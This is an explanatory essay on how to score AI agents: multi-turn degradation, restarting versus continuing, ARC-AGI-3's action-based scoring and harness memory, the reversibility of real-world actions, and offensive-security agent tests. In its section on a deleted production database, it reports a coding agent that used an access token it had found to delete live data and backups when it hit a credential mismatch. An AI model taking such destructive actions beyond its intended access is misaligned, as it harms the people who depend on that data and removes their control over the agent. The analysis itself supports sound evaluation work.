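A longer episode can lower success because the model works from everything already in the conversation, including its own mistakes. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split complete instructions into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

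Scores fell mostly because the models became less reliable. For a given instruction, scores in the best tenth of conversations dropped by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad conversations more than doubled. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and keep relying on that answer after new information contradicted it.

One of their comparisons comes close to a test of continuing against restarting. When the user repeated every fragment in a final turn, GPT-4o scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the repetition. When it received the same fragments together in a new conversation, it scored 90.9%. The model had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points.

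Newer tests show the same pattern. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, reports relative drops of up to roughly 30% when users change their requests partway through. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to questions that require combining several facts, and reports that the drop persisted with every search method tested. The cause is less certain. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report that closing this gap recovers much of it. If they are right, these results apply less to an agent whose task is clear from the start and whose only unexpected problem is a missing file.

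Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed that ambiguity with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested without step-by-step reasoning, still made an error within 15 turns more than half the time.

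To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better than smaller models did, but they were no better at handling histories with errors. An agent whose earlier errors make it less accurate is less likely to succeed at each successive step, which is when fresh starts do better than one long episode.

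Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may matter less now, since most current agents reason this way. But Laban and colleagues found that the performance of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much in multi-turn conversations as that of the other models, so reasoning does not protect against every kind of bad history. Recovery-Bench is another reason for caution, because models there did worse when given a fuller record of another model's failed actions.

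*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. If a first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and later attempts in the same conversation succeed with a lower probability p₁, clean restarts must do better, because every attempt then succeeds with probability p₀. With values for the coding benchmark SWE-bench of 76.1% for p₀ and 11.3% for p₁, three clean attempts succeed 98.6% of the time and three in one conversation 81.2%. The theorem is correct, but it assumes the point in dispute, that leftover errors cause the lower later rate. Tasks that survive a first attempt are also harder on average, which would lower the later rate even without leftover errors. The 98.6% figure also depends on treating all tasks as equally hard, the same mistake that made the average a poor guide to the retry baseline.

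However, an agent can continue its work without keeping the whole conversation. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, which was possible because it needed only the latest total. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages over several turns, shortening the context raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 42.0% to 47.8%, still far below its 76.1% in a single turn. An agent repairing a server could similarly keep the half-repaired server and replace the transcript with a short summary.

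### From short programs to whole repositories

The first equal-cost tests with language models used short programs and mostly favoured fresh starts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs, read the error messages, explain what had gone wrong and try again. They compared this with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. Ten initial programs with one repair each solved 5% more problems than 20 fresh programs, but two initial programs with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh ones. GPT-4 often misdiagnosed its own errors. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead, the share of repairs that worked rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

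A year later, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared elaborate coding agents with simple baselines in *AI Agents That Matter*. One baseline called the model up to five times, stopping when its program passed the example tests. Another did the same but raised the temperature with each try. On the 164 short problems in Chen and colleagues' test set, this second baseline was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents, which debugged or reflected on their failures, cost over 50% more than that baseline, and a third cost over 50 times more.

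Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy. This is a fair warning to anyone who credits a gain to reflection without checking what retries would achieve, but it is too harsh when a user has the tests and wants a working program. Kapoor and colleagues allow that reflection might help more on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

Restarting wastes more work when an agent is fixing a bug in a large code project, because the new run has to read much of the project again before it can change anything. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs by open models on such tasks to simulate stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded run on the same task. The two runs shared a limit of between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens. Under a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting the half of runs that a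 predictor rated least promising lowered the share of tasks solved by 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with letting every run continue. Continuing solved more tasks at lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of model, limit and stopping rule.

Restarting only the runs that were going to fail would help, but the researchers could not identify them. When given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, their predictors picked the successful one about half the time, as expected by chance. A predictor that used only the agent's past success rate on each task could rank runs from different tasks very well, which is another reason to compare runs task by task. Because the predictors could not separate good runs from bad ones within a task, a restart replaced one run with another that was no better on average and had 20,000 fewer tokens in which to finish. These results are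 strong evidence against abandoning coding runs partway through, but they don't show that the agents learned from their failures.

Continuing an episode helps partly because it keeps the work already done. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that abandoned unpromising runs. Restarting them from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while passing the abandoned run's code edits to its replacement raised it to 71.8%.

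Agents can do better by continuing their existing work than by restarting with notes on past failures. In *AgentRewind* (2026), agents on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 succeeded 78.7% of the time when they continued and 70.8% when they restarted with notes on their earlier attempts. For pure reasoning, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found that continuing a partial line of thought beat restarting in all 9 cases with matched token budgets. With a large enough budget, however, restarts caught up in 9 of 13 cases, so the earlier reasoning had mostly saved tokens rather than made new solutions possible.

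The better choice can also depend on the model. Hasan and colleagues stopped unfinished proofs at several points and compared continuing for another 200,000 tokens with starting a fresh attempt of the same length. Restarting worked better for Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.5, and continuing worked better for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, although the difference was large only for Muse Spark. When the researchers supplied a proof strategy, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within the first 200,000 tokens, so longer attempts could add little. Opus completed 113 within that limit and 153 with eight times as many tokens. A cutoff based on GPT-5.5's results would have ended many of Opus's attempts when it had a workable strategy and only needed more time.

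## Scoring agents so that blind search earns little

The equal-cost test shows how well blind retrying does on an existing task. Evaluators designing a new test can also choose tasks and a scoring rule that make blind retrying score poorly. Researchers who train agents on video games faced this problem early, and the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a recent and unusually thorough attempt to solve it.

### Memorized moves in Atari games

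From 2013, many researchers tested learning agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. The games were deterministic, so the same sequence of button presses from the same start always had the same result. A method called the Brute exploited this by restarting a game repeatedly, mostly replaying the moves that had scored best so far and occasionally trying something else. It got high scores, but the sequences it found did not depend on what the screen showed.

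Machado, Bellemare and colleagues proposed a remedy called "sticky actions" in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018). At each step, the environment has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating its previous action. If every move in a planned sequence of 20 differs from the one before, the chance that all 20 happen as planned is only 0.3%. Unlike a memorized sequence, an agent that watches the screen can correct for a repeated move. The Brute's scores fell sharply under sticky actions. The equivalent for the web service is to move the configuration file in every episode, so that a path that worked last time doesn't help.

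Go-Explore soon reopened the dispute. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed it for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent can play for a long time without scoring. Go-Explore saved the state of the game whenever it reached a new place. It repeatedly restored a promising saved state and made random moves from there. Because it never had to play its way back, random moves were enough to take it deep into the game.

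Critics objected that restoring saved states bypassed the difficulty that sticky actions were meant to create. The researchers replied that many real agents can train in a simulator, so randomness matters only when someone tests the finished agent. They trained a neural network on the sequences Go-Explore had found and tested it with sticky actions. It averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. This is good evidence that the finished network could respond to what happened on the screen, but not that Go-Explore could have found those sequences without saved states. Its lead over agents without them is therefore partly due to what the researchers allowed. A 2021 version addressed this by learning to play its way back to promising places.

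### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games for testing agents. Chollet, who defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, co-founded the foundation. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can use some combination of five buttons, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it what the buttons do or how to win, so it has to find out by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

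These games are also deterministic, and memorizing them works as well as it did for the Brute. The foundation published a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves. To guard against memorization, it keeps the other 110 games hidden and makes them different from the public ones, so a memorized sequence is useless in them. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

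The designers also check that random play rarely wins. Their software plays up to a million random moves and rejects a game if those moves solve any level after the first. It then maps the states a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win. The designers reject a level if random play solves it more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they are more lenient with the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In the game ls20, random play solves the first level once in 355 attempts. A lucky win contributes at least 13 bits on an ordinary level but only 8.5 bits on the first level of ls20.

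Without this check, a score based on the number of actions would do little to penalize blind search. In the forgiving version of the ten-step task, which keeps all progress, a random agent needs about 50 actions. If people needed 30, the random agent would look 60% as efficient. By contrast, if random play solved a level once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt were as long as a human solution, a random agent would need about 10,000 times as many actions as a person.

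### The square of human efficiency

For each level that an agent completes, the benchmark compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person. In the forgiving ten-step task, squaring would lower the random agent's score from 60% to 36%.

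To get the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player. According to the changelog in ARC Prize's *Actions*, part of the benchmark's documentation, the baseline used to be the second-best person's count, which made it harder for an agent to score well.

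A cap limits how much an agent can gain by finding a shortcut. The paper describes this cap inconsistently. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which allows a level score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. Either way, an agent can make up for a slow level with a fast one, but it can't score more than 100% on any game.

Later levels count for more, which reduces the value of a lucky win on a tutorial level. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last five fifteenths. An agent that completes only the first four levels can score at most 66.7%, however fast it is.

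To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 would be stopped after 50 and score zero on the level instead of 1%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for the level itself, since an agent that slow could earn less than 4% on it. But the cutoff also keeps the agent from later levels, which it can't reach without completing earlier ones. Suppose an agent in a five-level game matches people on the first level, needs six times as many actions on the second while it works out a new rule, and then matches them on the last three. It would score 87% without the cutoff and 6.7% with it.

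An evaluator testing whether agents learn from failure should avoid such a rule or make it much looser, because it can hide an agent that learns slowly and then uses what it has learned.

Squaring also rewards gambling. On the last level of a game, an agent that always takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, while one that matches the person half the time and otherwise fails averages 50%. Testing on more games makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this advantage. Publishing the share of levels completed alongside the score would at least reveal it.

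### How resets and undo count

An agent could defeat an action count if it could restart after failing and have only its best attempt scored. ARC Prize counts every submitted command that affects the game's state as an action. Reasoning, calls to outside tools and retries inside the model don't count. Undoing a move changes the game's state, so by this definition it counts as an action. If one of five options is right, an agent that tries them in turn and undoes each wrong one uses five actions on average, where an informed agent would use one.

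The documentation is less clear about resets. An agent can restart the current level, and must do so after losing a game. The general definition implies that the reset command itself counts as an action, but ARC Prize doesn't explicitly confirm this. It matters much more whether the moves made before a reset count. Suppose a person needs 10 actions, and an agent makes 8 wrong moves, resets the level and then solves it in 10. The agent scores 31% if all its moves count, or 28% if the reset counts too, but 100% if the count restarts after a reset. The paper refers to the total number of actions on first exposure, which implies that the earlier moves count.

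The same rule has to apply to the human baseline. Human testers could also reset levels, and some did so after finding a solution, to improve their efficiency. This would make little sense if their earlier moves still counted, so they may have misunderstood the rule, or their counts may have restarted. If the counts restarted, the baseline would omit some of the exploration that counts against the agent. An evaluator who copies this design should state the rule for both people and agents.

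Competition mode, which the foundation requires for its contest on the data-science website Kaggle, blocks independent retries of a whole game. An agent may start each game only once, can't see its score while playing and can reset only the current level. Unless its own harness erases its memory, the agent can restart a level from a clean state and use what it learned from the last failure. The actions it took in the failed attempt still count against its score.

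### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent could get the same score by completing only the first level of three in every ten games, using twice as many actions as a human. The foundation contrasted such scores with a human figure of 100%, but the two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the ten testers completed each game, at any speed. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

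In a trial competition in 2025, search scored higher than the launch models later did, although the games were different and the foundation was not yet squaring the scores. The winner scored 12.58% and used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the states it had seen. The foundation says both explored as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance.

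By September 2026, scores were far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports commercial models' results on the 55 hidden games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

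*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with the Provider Adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in the Standard harness.

| Model | Result from | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
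| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The research group Tufa Labs won the Kaggle contest, where entries must run offline, with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers to the first eligible agent to score 100%. Contestants build their entries specifically for these games, so their scores partly reflect the designers' skill. ARC Prize uses general-purpose models in its own tests to reduce this problem.

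Blind search in the games can't explain Astra's results. With the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6%, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Random play would rarely solve even one ordinary level in so few moves. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could complete the games. It now observes that a leading model either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person.

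### Why keeping the reasoning helped so much

The gap between the harnesses is evidence about adaptation, because the games and the model are the same and the main difference is what the agent remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the gap arises. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8%, so it read the model's attempts and found two causes in the foundation's harness.

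The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind the moves, so it had to work the game out again at each step. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit. If an agent learned on its fifth move that a certain block is deadly, the record of that move could be deleted before the end of a long level.

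OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, a method it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much text because it no longer had to rethink the game at every step. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its official score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later found a larger gap in percentage points.

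This resembles the branching test's comparison of arms with and without memory. In these games, the agent's memory raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by about 37. Not all of that gain comes from learning from failure, since the agent also remembers successful moves and unfinished plans. In Recovery-Bench, by contrast, a fuller record of past actions lowered scores. Those agents inherited a weaker model's mistakes without its reasoning, whereas Sol and Astra were using their own reasoning.

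Astra's results at different reasoning settings fit OpenAI's explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with a low level of hidden reasoning and 35.2% with none. One likely reason is that a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, which also keeps hidden reasoning, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

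Memory helps more in some games than in others. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its past observations by writing code. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0.0% on another game. The foundation, which had given the team three games to work with and tested the harness on others, concludes that a harness designed around known games often fails on new ones.

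OpenAI argues that a generic harness disables features its customers use, so scores reflect the harness as much as the model. The foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and it values the Standard harness because it tests every company's models under the same conditions. It treats performance with a provider's own features as a separate question, and now publishes both results.

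The Provider Adapter score is more informative about whether an agent can adapt. The Standard harness discards what the agent concluded from a failure, which adaptation depends on, so it tests how well the agent can compensate by taking notes. The Standard score is still useful to someone whose own software will also discard the reasoning.

### What an action count leaves out

Because only actions in the game count, an agent can search as much as it likes outside it. Suppose it has worked out how the pieces in a puzzle move and needs to find the right sequence of ten moves, with five options for each. It could try all 9,765,625 sequences in its own simulation, then make the ten correct moves in the game and get full marks. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when the foundation gave it a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, model combat,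 predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened in the game.

Such a search may be brute force, but it works only if the simulation is accurate, and the agent had to build the simulation from what its actions revealed. The agent is what Dennett calls a Popperian creature, because its bad ideas fail in the simulation instead of in the game. So when measuring adaptation, it is reasonable to leave internal search out of the count, because the count still shows how much experience the agent needed, and independent retries waste experience.

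The score doesn't measure how much computing the agent needed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. A user choosing between an agent and a person, or between one long episode and several fresh ones, also needs the cost, which the foundation's leaderboard shows next to the score.

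The score also weights all actions equally. A move that ends the game counts the same as a harmless bump into a wall, except that the agent then needs extra moves to get back. The foundation suggests that fewer actions mean less exposure to danger, but on a live server one wrong command can delete the only copy of a file, so a short episode could still be disastrous.

The score also can't separate learning during a game from preparation before it. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games so that it needs fewer actions in a new one. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Hidden games with unfamiliar rules make such training less effective. But GPT-6 Astra appeared six months after the public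 games, and its action counts alone can't show how much of its efficiency came from training.

One partial check is to count the actions used to learn a level separately from those needed to play it. For its human testers, the foundation estimates the fewest actions that someone who already understood the level would need, and attributes the rest to exploration. If that minimum is 8, a person who takes 20 actions has used 12 to explore, and an agent that takes 10 has used 2. An agent that hardly explores in a game with new rules probably already had useful knowledge or guessed well. To test whether it can also revise a wrong belief, an evaluator could change a rule partway through a level and count the extra actions the agent needs.

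The foundation accepts that its games are much simpler than the real world. Their rules are deterministic and never change unexpectedly, and each game has a definite way to win. The foundation calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that the model is generally intelligent. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require agents to create new ideas.

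## Checking whether real actions can be undone and tried again

An agent that loses a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game can reset it, but someone whose web service is down may have no equivalent reset. On the setting view, an evaluator should report pass@k if the real task can be reset and retried, and otherwise report the success rate of a single attempt, along with what the failures break. The evaluator can usually find out which case applies before running anything.

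### Questions about the setting

Four questions cover most of what matters. Can anyone restore the starting state or copy it? What does a failed attempt destroy or use up? Can anyone recognize a success? How many attempts can the user afford? For some ordinary tasks, the answers might be:

| Task | Can anyone restore the state? | What a failure costs | How to recognize success | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
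| Repairing a web service on a test server with snapshots | Yes | Computing time | A script checks the reply | pass@k, with k set by the budget |
| Repairing the same service live, with no backup | No | Downtime, perhaps the only copy of a file | The same script | Success in one attempt, and the damage |
| Writing a program that has a thorough test suite | Yes | Computing time | The tests | pass@k, with k set by the budget |
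| Emailing a customer | No | The customer has read it | The customer's reply, days later | Success in one attempt |

There are cases in between. A login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords allows four mistakes before it does any harm.

Suppose a success is worth G to the user and each failure loses L, including the computing. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth making if pG is more than (1 − p)L, so p has to be above L/(G + L). If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the agent has to succeed more than half the time. If the loss is 49 times the gain, it has to succeed more than 98% of the time. Being allowed to retry doesn't lower this threshold when attempts are independent, because each attempt has the same odds and stakes as the last.

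An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts fails 19 times, on average, before it succeeds. On a server that can be restored from a snapshot after each attempt, those failures use only computing time. If each failed repair of a live server adds ten minutes of downtime, the agent causes an average of more than three hours of downtime before it succeeds.

### What it takes to restore a state

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents can revise work in progress, notes that an evaluator can always erase an agent's memory by deleting text from the conversation, but whether the world can be restored to its earlier state depends on what the agent did to it. The paper proposes a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 for each task. The ratio depends on the agent's tools, so an evaluator can know it before the agent starts.

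Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever is acting must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They use these conditions to sort agents' actions into five classes, and applied the classes to 536 tools that connect agents to services such as GitHub and Stripe:

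| Class | Meaning | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | 62.1% |
| Restorable | The action meets all three conditions | 5.8% |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | Nobody can take back or make up for the result | 21.5% |

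By this count, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible. The count is rough because it uses draft labels. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with undoing are more informative. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text and erased the colleague's work every time. In another, the agent committed a change in Git, and a colleague then committed one too. The usual undo command removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added, although the database then looked exactly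 as it had at the start. These are constructed cases with two or four sample texts each, so they show that undoing can go wrong but not how often it does.

Pass@k scores are based on the assumption that resets between attempts are harmless. Restoring a snapshot twenty times does no damage on a test server, but on a live server each restoration could wipe whatever other people and programs had saved since the snapshot.

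### A deleted production database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and recent backups of PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, the agent responded to a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider that held both the live data and the backups. It used an access token it had found, and the company had not realized that the token allowed this.

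Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single command to the provider and caused a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* described months of customer data as wiped out, but The Verge says the company eventually recovered the data. The Verge also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account, which may be wrong.

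An evaluator deciding whether a setting can be reset needs to know whether its backups would survive the worst thing the agent has permission to do. PocketOS had backups, so checking only that they existed would have suggested the setting was resettable. By Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the deletion seems to have been hard to recover from rather than irreversible, but running twenty attempts is impractical when each reset takes 30 hours.

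The agent also found a way past an obstacle without giving up or repeating itself, which is what a recovery test rewards. In a resettable test environment, the same command would have counted as one failed episode, or even as a success if the verifier checked only the credentials. An evaluator can catch such a command by placing data unrelated to the task in the environment and checking afterwards that it is still there.

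### Web agents that need to go back a page

Retrying also causes trouble in much more routine work. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a web agent that tries several actions from a given page, uses a model to score the pages they lead to, and returns to the most promising one to continue. This search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites.

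The result depended partly on how well success was recognized. On a subset of 200 tasks, search raised the success rate from 24.5% to 37.0% when a model scored the pages, and to 43.5% when the benchmark's own verifier did. Search also depended on resets. To return to an earlier page, the software reset the whole site and replayed the actions that had led there, because a browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed. A real shop would not allow such resets. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo. They suggest keeping the search away from such actions, and expect it to be easier to use in programming and spreadsheets, where the agent can always go back.

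Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that agents should simulate actions before taking them. In their system, a language model predicts what each possible action would do and scores the predictions, and the agent carries out only the action with the best score. On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 17.6% of the time without planning, 23.6% with simulation and 26.2% with tree search. Tree search's lead over simulation amounts to about six tasks, which could easily be luck, and simulation was four to five times faster. Tree search was impossible on live websites because nobody could reset them. Simulation still worked there, raising success from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another set of 104.

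Newer work is less encouraging about simulation. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tests agents that decide for themselves whether to consult a simulator before they act, and finds that they fail to use it to look ahead. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) points out that an agent choosing among simulated actions still has to carry one out, even if all of them are bad. It proposes telling the model why it should reject those actions and asking it for others. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) concludes that simulation adds little when agents have a tutorial to follow. Perhaps the tutorial already describes what each action will do.

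*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) keeps backtracking but tries to limit it to actions that can be undone. Scrolling or opening a menu changes only the page, while submitting a form may change data on the server. The agent puts off risky actions until it has explored the safe ones. It treats most buttons as risky, then checks the network traffic after each click to see whether the click sent a change to the server. If it did, the agent abandons all earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one. Before returning to an earlier page, the agent tries the route in a separate browser tab and cancels the return if anything looks different from before.

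With GPT-4o, this agent solved 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a related benchmark, and about 40% of its successes involved going back at least once. Most of its ability did not come from backtracking, though. On a subset of 155 tasks, a basic version with no search solved 74. Further improvements without backtracking raised this to 85, and adding ordinary tree search reduced it to 80. Detecting destructive actions did not change the total, but also using that information to choose the next action raised it to 91, and rehearsing routes added two more.

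Detection is also crude, since only about 37% of the actions the agent flagged in advance changed anything permanently. The more reliable check comes after the click, in time to stop the agent from relying on outdated pages but too late to cancel an order.

### One attempt or many in security tests

Evaluators can also account for the difference between settings when scoring agents. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) allows hacking agents one attempt in persistent settings, such as a login page that locks accounts after repeated failures, and k attempts in resettable ones, such as analyzing a program on the attacker's own computer.

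The researchers tested the model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges: InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench. Success is easy to check in these challenges because the agent must submit a hidden string. More attempts raised the success rate on all three sets, but the gains shrank as the number of attempts, k, grew. The researchers then compared ways of spending a fixed budget of 8 hours on an H100 graphics processor, worth less than $36, on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF. The unmodified agent solved 58% of these tasks in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks.

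The gains were largest in the resettable setting, where the budget allowed up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each but only 5 attempts of 50 rounds, because each round uses more of the budget as the conversation gets longer. With a single attempt, the simplest way to use more of the budget is to let the agent run longer, but this stopped helping after 40 rounds, when the agent had used less than a third of it. Wei and colleagues show the gap between the settings by plotting success against budget used. They conclude that risk can vary widely between settings and that evaluators should assess each one separately.

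Their measure of the persistent setting is simply pass@1 on the same resettable challenges. It captures the loss of retries but leaves out the harm that a wrong move can do within the one attempt, since no account ever gets locked. Real persistent targets are presumably harder than it suggests. On the other hand, one attempt is too strict for their own example, because a login page that locks after several failures allows a few guesses. (If someone may notice the failures and step in, the number of attempts is itself uncertain.)

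The 40% also doesn't come only from independent retries, as some of the methods compared used earlier failures to improve later attempts. The model is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Scoring the same tasks under both rules is still worth copying, because it takes almost no extra work and lets readers pick the figure that fits their setting.

### How forgiving METR's tasks are

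A benchmark's own tasks may be more forgiving than the work they stand for. Kwa and colleagues checked this for METR's tasks by rating all but the shortest on 16 "messiness" factors, which are ways in which real work tends to be harder than test tasks. Four of the factors are close to the questions above:

- A task is "not easily resettable" if the agent would find it hard to get back to the starting state, even without having done anything obviously disastrous.
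- It has "irreversible mistake availability" if a fairly weak human professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their best possible score in the first half of their time.
- It is "resource limited" if success depends on using something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses.
- It has "no provided verification mechanisms" if the agent can't check its answer along the way.

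Each factor that applies adds one point. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They say that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made it more expensive to measure how long people take.

Agents did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function with weak feedback, where every probe used up a limited resource. But agents improved about equally fast on messy and clean tasks. On tasks that take people under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025.

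This is only moderate evidence about irreversibility. The score combines 16 factors, so it can't isolate the effect of unforgiving mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also chose the factors partly because they expected agents to struggle with them. The 8-point slope can't extend very far either, because it would lower the success rate on a research paper by between 47 and 96 points.

METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes half the time. In a January 2026 note published by METR, one of the paper's main authors wrote that this is not the length of task that people can safely hand over, though readers often take it that way. The author pointed out that some critical, hard-to-check tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. By the calculation above, this is the threshold when a failure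 does 49 times as much harm as a success does good. The tasks METR uses can't show whether a model is that reliable. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

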